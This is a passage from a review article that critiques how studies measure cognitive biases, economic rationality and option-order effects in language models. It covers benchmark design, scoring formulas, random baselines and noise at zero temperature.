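Both changes also made people less consistent, but GPT-3.5's consistency dropped more. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 almost always bought less of a good as its price rose. With the new wording, that relation nearly vanished for the risky assets and reversed for the money shared with a stranger. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 hardly affected the index but produced more unusable answers. The researchers suspect that when the task looked unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases from its training text, such as an equal split or "all or nothing".

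The estimated preferences behind the choices suggest that an equally simple rule may explain the high scores. People's estimated preferences differed between the four sets, as one would expect for choices as different as investments and dinners. GPT-3.5's were almost the same in all four, and close to those that would result from dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt. For example, if a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, 75 of 100 points go to the first good and 25 to the second. Choices made this way never violate the axiom, and making them doesn't require knowing what the goods are. The estimates do not prove that GPT-3.5 followed such a rule, but they show that a near-perfect score may require nothing more.

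The index also doesn't measure whether the choices are good. An assistant that spent a household's whole food budget on tomatoes, whatever the price, would score 1. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this index and similar measures to test and train models, but warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still have terrible beliefs and goals. Andrews also proposes making the test harder by using more goods and more budgets than Chen and colleagues did, and by pooling the answers to differently worded versions of the same problem, so that contradictions between them lower the score.

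### Preferences and beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested preferences and beliefs separately in twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. From each of four families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama), they chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Each model answered sixteen questions from psychology experiments 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.5 in the main tests. Six questions concerned preferences, such as loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) and the discounting of future rewards. Ten concerned beliefs, including the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect, anchoring and overconfidence. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the most common human error) or neither.

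Binz and Schulz's pairs also include one preference question. In one scenario, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a separate scenario, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-3 showed a slight tendency in the same direction, gambling 52% of the time in the first and 62% in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority human choices in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure amount.

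Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure amount in both scenarios as rational. They classify gambling in both as "neither", although someone who likes risk could do that without contradiction. This does not affect the large models' results on this question, because none of them gambled in both scenarios.

For the four large models, these are the numbers of questions on which significantly more than half of the answers were rational or human-like:

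| Model | Preferences: rational (of 6) | Preferences: human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: rational (of 10) | Beliefs: human-like (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The newer large models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older models on questions about beliefs, but 23 points less often on questions about preferences. The large models also gave rational answers 24 points more often than the smaller ones on beliefs, but 33 points less often on preferences. Bini and colleagues guess, without having tested either idea, that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answer.

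Asking each question 100 times makes this pattern look firmer than it is. In 53 of the 64 combinations of large model and question, either every answer was rational or none was, so the repetition added little. The comparison rests on six questions in one group and ten in the other, with a single question for most biases. The belief questions also have published answers, and a model that remembered more of them would show the same improvement. The comparison of sizes is loose too, because it treats GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4. The paper gives no figure for GPT-4o's size and lists a higher score for it than for GPT-4 on a general test of knowledge.

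Two further experiments used new material, with the six models that could read charts. In the first, a model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is random and ρ is the share of each value that carries over to the next. At ρ = 0 the latest value is no guide to the next one. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, which makes them overreact to recent values. The smaller models did the same, while the large ones came close to the true ρ when forecasting one step ahead. That agrees with the results on beliefs. But the large models did overreact when forecasting five steps ahead. Telling them the form of the rule made their one-step forecasts worse, which it had not done for people.

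The other experiment asked how much of 1,000 units of money a model would invest in each of 1,000 stocks after seeing a chart of its price. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of the chart show good returns. The coefficients show that small models tended to invest less in such stocks. The large GPT and Gemini models did too, though less strongly, and Claude 3 Opus was the only large model that leaned in the human direction. The paper reports that large models depend more on this visual salience than small ones do, and so are more human-like, but these results support a weaker claim.

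Bini and colleagues had little success correcting the biases with prompts. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preferences and 3 on beliefs. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about 4 points on preferences and made no clear difference on beliefs. For the three questions most closely tied to prospect theory, the researchers also tested additions to the rational-investor prompt. A four-step guide to calculating expected utility made no significant difference. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points.

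The researchers blame an overload of information. Perhaps the models imitated the behaviour in the summary and ignored the warning. The answer format may also have contributed, since it required the choice first and a short explanation afterwards, so the models chose before they wrote down any reasoning.

### Reasoning models and attitudes to risk

A more recent benchmark suggests that reasoning models do not continue the trend towards human-like preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy four axioms that together are equivalent to maximising expected utility. Besides transitivity, these include *completeness*, which requires a model to be able to compare any two options. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Independence* requires a preference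 between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Across several model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not.

Tak and colleagues then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble, it switched almost exactly where their expected values were equal. It weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, valued money almost in proportion to the amount, and showed little loss aversion. These preferences are nearly the opposite of those that Bini and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the tasks differed and the detailed estimates come from a single model.

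Both studies found *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Qwen3-4B usually preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet with unknown odds. That choice alone breaks no rule, because the unknown odds could be worse than even. But it is contradictory to prefer an urn that is half red and half black to one whose mixture is unknown both when betting on red and when betting on black, since the two colours cannot both make up less than half of the second urn. Bini and colleagues used two questions from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment on this contradiction, and all four of their large models gave the human-like answer every time. The norm is still open to dispute, since, as Andrews points out, some people would want a system facing real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity.

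Models that must answer at once may be more cautious than Qwen3-4B was. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and reply with a single token. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10%, and the other a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so an investor's portfolio would depend on which company's model gave the advice. Buchanan and Foster argue that no choice is correct in the abstract when return and safety conflict, so they do not call any of these attitudes wrong. They also trained one open model to reproduce several preset levels of risk aversion, which it did accurately.

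The models did better on rules that apply regardless of risk preference. They almost always rejected an investment that was worse on both return and risk, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. They did less well on invariance. A model's strength of preference for an option could change when that option was moved within the list or when a plainly inferior third option was added. These shifts seldom reversed a choice unless the model was close to indifferent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that such tests can help diagnose a particular model but do not show that it has a stable utility function, because results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject of the choice.

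Benchmarks do not always distinguish preferences from errors. The economics part of *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* counts risk attitude, loss aversion and time preference as measures of rationality, alongside errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. A model that scores worse on the first three may only be taking more or less risk than another, or giving less weight to later rewards.

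## Large benchmarks that compare two versions of a question

A paired test can show what causes a model to choose badly, because its two versions differ only in the feature meant to trigger the bias. Regret and consistency scores can show only that the model chooses badly.

### One budget, asked about twice

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 30,000 such tests. In one of their anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company setting a budget for promoting a new service on social media. In the control version, the model chooses what share to allocate from eleven options, 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment version adds a question just before this choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model answers each version without seeing its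 other answer. If it chooses 30% in the control and 60% in the treatment, it has moved towards the 87%, as a person probably would. Malberg and colleagues turn each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1, with positive scores for shifts in the human direction.

Nobody knows the right budget for this campaign, so an answer of 60% is informative only when compared with the model's answer to the other version. The comparison also removes the effect of tendencies that influence both answers equally, such as favoring generous budgets. Because the scenario is new, the model can't simply repeat a textbook answer. Talboy and Fuller's question about African countries in the United Nations lacked this comparison, which made its results hard to interpret.

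However, nothing in the prompt indicates that 87 is arbitrary, and a manager who heard the extra question from a superior might reasonably take it as a hint.

### From 30 templates to 30,000 tests

In *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already built a benchmark with paired tests of this kind, BiasBuster, but it covered five biases and a single situation, student admissions. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reuses the admissions setting. In its paired test, the model is given the same student profile twice and asked once whether it would admit the student and once whether it would reject them.

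To get more variety, Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates with gaps for each bias. GPT-4o filled the gaps to suit a scenario, following instructions such as "Do not include any numbers". Where both versions had the same gap, the program used the same text in both. A separate generator supplied values such as the 87. GPT-4o also wrote the scenarios, by listing eight management jobs in each of 25 industries and inventing a decision for each job. The researchers read all 200 scenarios and replaced those for three industries where they found something implausible. They chose the 30 biases mainly by how often publications on management mention them. They generated five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, for a total of 30,000.

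They then checked 300 tests by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. For seven biases, they also checked automatically whether the inserted text followed the instructions, and between 96.7% and 100% of it did. GPT-4o evidently filled the gaps well, but these checks could not reveal problems in the templates themselves. Each bias has only one pair of templates, so any such problem affects all 1,000 of its tests.

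Some of the templates have problems. The one for *information bias*, the desire for information that could not change a decision, uses two different questions instead of one question with and without a trigger. In the control version, the model reports how confident it is about a course of action, and in the treatment version it reports whether it needs more information. A model that reports both confidence and a need for more information gets a high score, though a careful manager could give both answers.

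*Survivorship bias* means drawing conclusions from successes alone. In the test, the model rates how useful a trait is for telling good candidates from bad ones. The control version gives the share of each group that has the trait, and the two shares are almost equal, between 90% and 95%. The treatment version gives only the share among the good candidates. A sensible reader would call the trait useless in the control version and be unsure in the treatment version, and so would get a positive score.

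The test of loss aversion offers a sure gain of *a* or a gamble with an even chance of winning *λa* or losing *a*, where *λ* is more than 2. The paper describes the gamble as the more profitable option on average. Its expected value is

½λa − ½a = (λ − 1)a/2

which is greater than *a* only if *λ* is more than 3. At *λ* = 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75*a*, and the sure gain is better even for someone with no aversion to losses at all. With a larger *λ*, a preference for the sure gain might still be ordinary risk aversion.

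### Mostly human directions, with two exceptions

Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.2 1B, with one billion parameters, to GPT-4o. They set the temperature to zero, let each model reason before choosing, and reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. The average score was positive for the great majority of the biases. It was 0.54 for information bias, 0.41 for survivorship bias and the framing effect, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Random answers would average about zero, so guessing can't explain these results. The templates make the figures for framing and anchoring more trustworthy than the other three. The framing test, for example, describes the same measurement as either a success rate or the matching failure rate, and a sensible reader should rate both the same.

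Averages hide large differences between models. On anchoring, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.67 and WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05.

Two biases had strongly negative averages. *Status-quo bias* is a preference for keeping things as they are. Its test labels one of two options the status quo and, in place of the usual control version, has a second version that moves the label to the other option. The models tended to choose the option without the label. The *disposition effect* is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, and the models tended to do the opposite. Neither result shows that the models were rational. A model that chooses by the label alone systematically violates the norm of invariance, even if people usually violate it in the other direction.

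Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or general capability. Google's Gemini models were among the least biased and also among the more capable. Llama 3.2 1B also had surprisingly low bias scores, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests, so the researchers doubt that its answers reflect good reasoning.

### A benchmark without a control version

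*The Bias is in the Details* covers fewer biases (eight) but more models (45), and reports over 2.8 million answers. The researchers worked with psychologists to write 220 question templates. A program filled in each template 25 times and produced five versions of every result, from a bare question to one with much more background and instructions. Each model therefore received 27,500 prompts, and 20 of the models received them at several temperatures. All the answers come from only 220 situations, with between 20 and 40 for each bias.

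These researchers classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, whereas Malberg and colleagues compared answers with and without a trigger. One of their examples offers two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second is a framing error, because the first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time. That question has a correct answer, so it doesn't need a control, but others do. A model that chooses a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average may be averse to losses or to risk, or may tend to pick the first option, and a second version of the question is needed to tell which.

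Averaged over all eight biases, the models showed "bias-consistent behavior" in 17.8% (OpenAI's o4-mini) to 57.3% (Qwen2.5 0.5B) of instances. The range is much wider for single biases. Gemma 2 27B gave practically no biased answers on confirmation bias, while Qwen2.5 1.5B gave biased answers 87% of the time on framing. Unrelated answers count as unbiased, so a model can get a lower rate by failing to address the question.

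The paper does not report how often random answers would count as biased. A random answer would pick the wrong surgeon half the time. Another example describes people laughing as you enter a room and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a random answer would be biased two times in three. The five models with at most 1.5 billion parameters all have average rates between 52% and 57%. Guessing on questions with two options would produce about the same rates, so these results need not mean that small models are strongly biased.

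This also affects the paper's conclusion that larger models are less biased, with most of the improvement coming below 32 billion parameters. Some of that improvement may come from models understanding the question instead of guessing. Size also explains little of the variation in scores, about 20% for the bias where it matters most and under 1% for representativeness. The abstract says that models above 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases", while the conclusion speaks of a reduction of up to 39.5%. The number is exactly the gap between 57.3% and 17.8%, not a share of cases, and probably compares the worst model with the best one.

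Adding detail to the prompt had mixed effects. For availability bias, the rate of biased answers fell from 28% with the least detailed prompt to 13% at the fourth level of detail. For *overattribution*, which means blaming someone's behaviour on their character when circumstances might explain it, the rate rose from 33% to 48% by the third level. The more detailed prompts often also asked for objective or accurate answers, so these changes do not show the effect of background information alone.

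Representativeness had the highest rate, at about 53%. In the paper's example, one person wears overalls and boots, the other wears dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which of them is the therapist rather than the electrician. The researchers count choosing the second person as biased because they consider both equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about a person's job, as the description of Steve was in Talboy and Fuller's test, so a model that uses them is not obviously making a mistake.

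### The same models in both benchmarks

Eight models appear in both studies under the same name and size, which makes a direct comparison possible. The scores below come from Malberg and colleagues, and the percentages are the rates of biased answers in *The Bias is in the Details*:

| Model | Anchoring score | Anchoring, biased answers | Framing score | Framing, biased answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
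| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.15 | 35.7% | 0.10 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 46.5% | 0.39 | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 45.8% | 0.53 | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 33.6% | 0.46 | 41.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 | 40.0% | 0.44 | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.33 | 33.3% | 0.35 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 31.7% | 0.47 | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.63 | 23.9% | 0.37 | 44.2% |

The two studies use different units, so a score of 0.39 can't be compared with a rate of 39%. They also rank the models differently. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is about 0.05 for anchoring and −0.29 for framing, though with eight models neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, shows the least anchoring of the eight in one study and nearly the most in the other.

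Differences between the questions probably explain much of this. An anchoring example in *The Bias is in the Details* mentions 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in the state. A large model will know that the answer is over 20 million, regardless of the number it has just read, but it can't recall a correct figure for a made-up marketing budget. Someone choosing a model for a company's planning department would learn more from the budget test, but neither test measures a general tendency to anchor that holds across tasks.

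Results are easier to compare when studies share their questions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reused 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. The researchers drew the tests at random from different scenarios and fixed the selection before testing any model, so they could not pick tests to suit the results. With only five tests per bias, one odd scenario can change an average substantially. The reused tests also keep any faults in their templates, such as the gamble that can be worth less than the sure gain.

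Other researchers have created new formats instead. Huang and colleagues pair a version of each question that contains a trigger with one that does not, while *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) presents nine biases as choices between three options. It is hard to convert between a biased answer to a three-option question and a two-step shift on an eleven-point scale.

### Paired tests on search agents

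Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked as agents, searching small collections of documents and choosing which to open. All the people and events in the documents were fictional, so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

Xiao and Yu use "anchoring" to mean an effect of the order of search results. A typical question is who directed a certain symposium in 2003. The first page of results lists one document with the right name, one with the wrong name, and one that is irrelevant. Listing the wrong name first instead of the right one raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to be sure whether the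 share rose or fell. When they put all the relevant documents into the prompt, they could detect an order effect in only one model, Qwen3-Next.

Xiao and Yu note that the two conditions differ in the evidence available. The agents had less of it, so the comparison doesn't establish that searching itself makes models more biased. In the example that Xiao and Yu print, three documents support the right person and two the wrong one, so a model that sees all five can follow the majority. An agent had only three actions, enough for one search and two documents. If it opened the top two relevant results, it had one source for each person and no good way to decide. The sensible reply in that case is that the sources conflict. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials and Opus 5 in only 3%, which partly explains why their order effects differ.

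Their test of the sunk-cost effect has a better control. Each agent started with a record of ten searches that had led nowhere. The length of the record alone might keep an agent on the same line of enquiry, so the control was a record of nearly the same length containing ten irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to change course after the failed searches than after the irrelevant ones. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line 87% of the time after the irrelevant searches and 23.5% after the failed ones. For the other seven, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points.

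Xiao and Yu also presented identical work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in any model. Malberg and colleagues' test of *escalation of commitment*, a closely related bias, depends entirely on that contrast, attributing a bad decision to the model in one version and to someone else in the other. If an agent stays on the wrong path because of what the record contains, a test that changes only the attribution would miss the problem.

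To test for confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.5 for the smaller Luna, mostly because they retrieved fewer of the documents that contradicted the user. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document but still gave the user's answer in 45% of those cases. Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu point out that deference to the user could produce the same pattern. In *The Bias is in the Details*, by contrast, confirmation bias was the easiest of the eight biases to resist, and GPT-4.1 gave a biased answer less than 1% of the time. In that paper's example, a patient suspects flu, hears from a doctor that it might be strep, and has to decide which medicine to ask for.

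## How bias scores mix up bias, noise and answer format

A bias score depends on the measuring procedure as well as on the model. Two procedures can give the same model different scores on the same tests, and some scoring rules give their highest scores to a program that answers at random.

### One formula for thirty biases

Malberg and colleagues score most of their paired tests with the formula

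m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the number of the option that the model chose in the control version and a₂ the number it chose in the treatment version. The factor k is 1 or −1, which makes shifts in the human direction positive. For some tests, the researchers first replace each answer with its distance from a reference value.

Dividing by the larger answer makes the score measure relative change. Answers of 2 and 1 score 0.5, and so do answers of 10 and 5, although the first pair is one step apart and the second pair is five steps apart. The formula is most sensitive at the bottom of the scale. If the option numbers start at 0, a shift between 0% and 10% scores 1 or −1, the same as a shift between 0% and 100%.

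The formula also magnifies noise at the bottom of the scale. Suppose an unbiased model chooses randomly between options 5 and 6, with equal probability. Its two answers differ in half of the tests, and the score in those tests is equally likely to be 1/6 or −1/6. The *signed scores*, which keep the direction of each shift, average 0. The *absolute scores*, which keep only its size, average about 0.08. If the model instead chooses between options 1 and 2 in the same way, the absolute scores average 0.25.

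Malberg and colleagues also tested a program that picks options at random. Its signed scores average about 0, because upward and downward shifts are equally likely. Its absolute scores average 0.54. To see why, call the larger of two random answers M. The smaller one is equally likely to fall anywhere below M, so on average it is about half of M, and the difference between them is also about half of M. With eleven options numbered 0 to 10, the exact figure is a little higher. There are 121 possible pairs of answers, and for each M from 1 to 10, the absolute scores of the pairs in which M is the larger answer add up to M + 1. The average is therefore

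(2 + 3 + … + 11) / 121 = 65/121 ≈ 0.54

Numbering the same options 1 to 11 would lower it to 55/121, or about 0.45, without any change in behaviour.

The twenty language models in the paper's heatmap have average absolute scores between 0.32 and 0.41, all lower than the random program's. The heatmap's overall average of 0.36 counts the random program as a twenty-first model. Without it, the average is 0.35. The averages for single biases also include the random program, so the figure for anchoring should be 0.41 instead of 0.39.

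Absolute scores are a poor basis for ranking models because a program that answers at random gets the highest score of all. If two models have the same biases, the more erratic one will usually score higher. Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between a model's overall bias and its size or capability, but they used absolute scores, so differences in noise may have hidden a link.

Ignoring direction prevents a model's reversed disposition effect from cancelling out its anchoring when scores are averaged across biases. Averaging the signed scores within each bias first, and dropping the sign only afterwards, also prevents this, and it cancels out most of the noise. The random program's signed averages for anchoring, framing and loss aversion are 0.00, 0.01 and −0.01.

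*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses the same formula but reports only absolute scores, without a random baseline. It tests whether an earlier message from a user changes a model's bias. Without such a message, the average scores of its eight models ranged from 0.342 to 0.437. A neutral message raised the average for seven of them, by 0.019 to 0.086, and the paper concludes that conversation itself inflates bias. But each increase also brings the model closer to the random level, so more random answers would explain the increases equally well. Signed scores could help separate the two explanations, because a stronger bias moves them away from zero and noise does not.

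Simple counts of biased results also need to be compared with chance. Huang and colleagues reused 3,000 of Malberg's tests and called a model biased on a test if its two answers were more than one option apart. If shifts in both directions count, a program choosing at random from eleven options would be counted as biased in 74% of tests.

### The order of the options

Huang and colleagues measured option-order effects with 360 opinion questions from BiasMonkey, which Tjuatja and colleagues published in 2024. One question asks whether the average American family's standard of living will get better, stay about the same or get worse. Across the 360 questions, GPT-4o-mini chose the first option 79.0% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 77.1% and Qwen2.5-72B 77.6%. The stated chance level is 36.8%, the average of 1/k across the questions, where k is the number of options in each.

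A model may choose the first option because of its content rather than its position. If many questions list the optimistic answer first, an optimistic model will often choose the first option even if the order has no effect on it. Reordering the options can test for this. When the researchers shuffled them and added a note that the order was random, their measure of "position independence" rose by 40.5 points. The measure is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of first choices. It was 0.44 at the original p of 78%, so the rise implies that p moved to about 42% or 58%. If p fell to 42%, which is close to chance, much of the original preference may have been for the content of the first option. The note could also have changed the models' behaviour, and because the researchers made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated. The measure also gives its top score at p = 50%, which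 is an odd standard because a model guessing on these questions would choose the first option about 37% of the time and score only 0.74.

In a cleaner test, Huang and colleagues asked the models to compare 100 pairs of texts, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often a model chose the text shown first both times. The rates were 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. A model choosing at random would do this for 25% of pairs, and with 100 pairs, GPT-4o-mini's rate is not clearly above that.

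A model's tendency to pick the first option can be mistaken for another bias. Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure 100 coins and a gamble but picks whichever is listed first 78% of the time. It will look risk-averse if the sure amount always comes first and risk-seeking if the gamble does. Using each order in half the trials brings the average rate of choosing the gamble to 50%, which correctly reflects the model's indifference.

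A preference for options in a certain position can also hide a bias, and balancing the order doesn't solve that problem. If a model always takes the first option in a paired test, it gives the same answer to the control and treatment versions and scores 0, so it appears free of bias even though it ignored the question. Reversing the options in both versions changes both answers, but they still match, so the score stays at 0.

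Other models favour later options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested models that imitate the opinions of particular groups and found that reversing the response scale moved their average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is two steps on an eleven-option scale, as large as many of the effects that bias tests look for. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this literature and concludes that the size of option-order effects is well established but their direction is not. The direction is hard to establish partly because a model may favour the label "A" rather than the first position. According to the same review, neither telling models that the order is random nor letting them reason step by step removes the problem. A tester can estimate the preference and correct for it, but this requires the probability of each option. Commercial services rarely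 provide these probabilities, so for most commercial models testers can only reorder the options.

Reordering reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In preliminary experiments for *SCOPE* (2025), randomising the order cut one measure of selection bias from 0.0191 to 0.0033, while removing the labels cut it only to 0.0101. Doing both lowered accuracy from 68% to 24%. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, averaged their results over both orders and still could not rule out some remaining effect of position.

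### The wording of the question

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, separated the effect of wording from noise. They studied stereotypes, but the method also applies to cognitive biases. They asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 statements, using five equivalent wordings at temperature zero. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

Some of these changes would have happened without any change in wording. For 320 of the combinations, the researchers also asked the identical question three times, and the answer changed in 6.3% of cases, compared with 10.5% when they used three different wordings. More than half of the apparent effect of wording was therefore noise, and the remaining difference of 4.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 1 to 7.5 points.

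Wording still affected the scores. Across the five wordings, the share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B and by 14 points for Llama 3 70B. Rewording the statements mostly preserved the ranking of the models, but changing the task altered it more. When the researchers turned the same statements into four kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once.

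Gan and colleagues then asked how best to use 200 answers per model, taking the model's average over 360 templates as the reference. Estimates from putting all 200 statements into one randomly chosen template were off by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading 200 answers at random over all the templates reduced this error to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%.

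Models can also react to changes that have nothing to do with a bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises the original BiasMonkey study, which put 2,578 pairs of questions to nine models. The models generally did not show human response biases. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that sway people and more sensitive to changes that should make no difference. A tester who tries only changes that sway people could mistake a model's general instability for a bias.

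Some models also prefer a particular answer word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models agree with whatever a question suggests, as people tend to do in surveys. It worded each question in five ways, including "do you agree" and "don't you agree". In English, the models tended to answer "no" instead. This could distort the student admissions test. A model that answers "no" both to admitting and to rejecting a student contradicts itself, and the test would record a bias even if its assessment of the student stayed the same.

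### Turning text into a choice

Before scoring a model's answer, a researcher has to decide which option the model chose. One method compares the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites evidence that the most probable first token often does not match what the model says when it answers freely. Asking for a fixed format can also change the answer. Gan and colleagues found that answers in a task's usual format agreed with answers in a structured one in only 61.2% of cases.

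*The Bias is in the Details* let models answer freely and used a program to identify their choices. The program searches the text for each option and weights it by whether positive or negative words appear nearby. This method could produce a framing effect by itself. In the question about two surgeons, the better one has an 11% *mortality* rate, so any discussion of that surgeon is likely to contain negative words like "death" and "risk". The program could then record the other surgeon as the model's choice, which counts as the biased answer.

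The requested format also affects how many answers are unusable. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave a personality questionnaire to five models, using three prompts. With a plain prompt, 1.99% of the answers were unusable because they matched none of the options. Asking for JSON, a structured data format, lowered this to 1.17% and eliminated refusals.

These shares are small, but in Malberg and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option a third of the time. With that many missing answers, the score depends on how the researcher treats them. Suppose a model gives 40 biased answers, 30 unbiased ones and 30 refusals. Its bias rate is 40% if refusals count as unbiased, as unrelated answers do in *The Bias is in the Details*, and 57% if the researcher leaves them out, as Gan and colleagues do. If the model had chosen an option every time, the rate could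 have been anywhere from 40% to 70%. *QSTN* (2025), a program for giving questionnaires to models, can remove the "don't know" option so that researchers can see how much a result depends on allowing it. It can also reverse the order of the options and paraphrase the questions.

### One answer or many

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation in a model's outputs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting. About 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's produced distinct outputs. When the prompts were slightly altered, these figures rose to 57% and 27%.

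*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes such variation to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and so change the text that follows, though the model's answer may stay the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. A model that strongly favors one option should therefore answer consistently, but one that gives two options nearly equal probability may change its answer because of rounding alone.

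Repeated samples at a higher temperature show which kind of model is being tested, but they may not add much else. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) analysed 287,996 ratings from three small open models at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and concluded that answers to identical prompts were effectively deterministic. The evidence is that results showed near-zero variation between whole repetitions of the procedure. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because variation between single answers would appear in the statistical model's residual error instead.

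Low variation in a model's answers can make a bias look large. Psychologists often report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose a new wording moves the average by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.2, which is small. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift gives an effect size of 3. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) notes this problem and adds that the effect size can't be calculated if a model always gives the same answer. Its experiments used several temperatures for this reason.

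Noise may also distort comparisons with people. Bao and Srikumar gave 14 models and 60 people pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer. The stories were based on known illusions about time. For example, an evening with nothing to do should feel longer to the person living through it than a busy one. People gave the expected answer to this kind of question 70% of the time and models 84%. Across all the illusions, models gave the expected answer 17 percentage points more often than people. Bao and Srikumar mention noise in the human answers as one possible reason. A person who is as prone to an illusion as a model will seem less prone to it if they sometimes misread a story.

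### Thousands of answers, few independent ones

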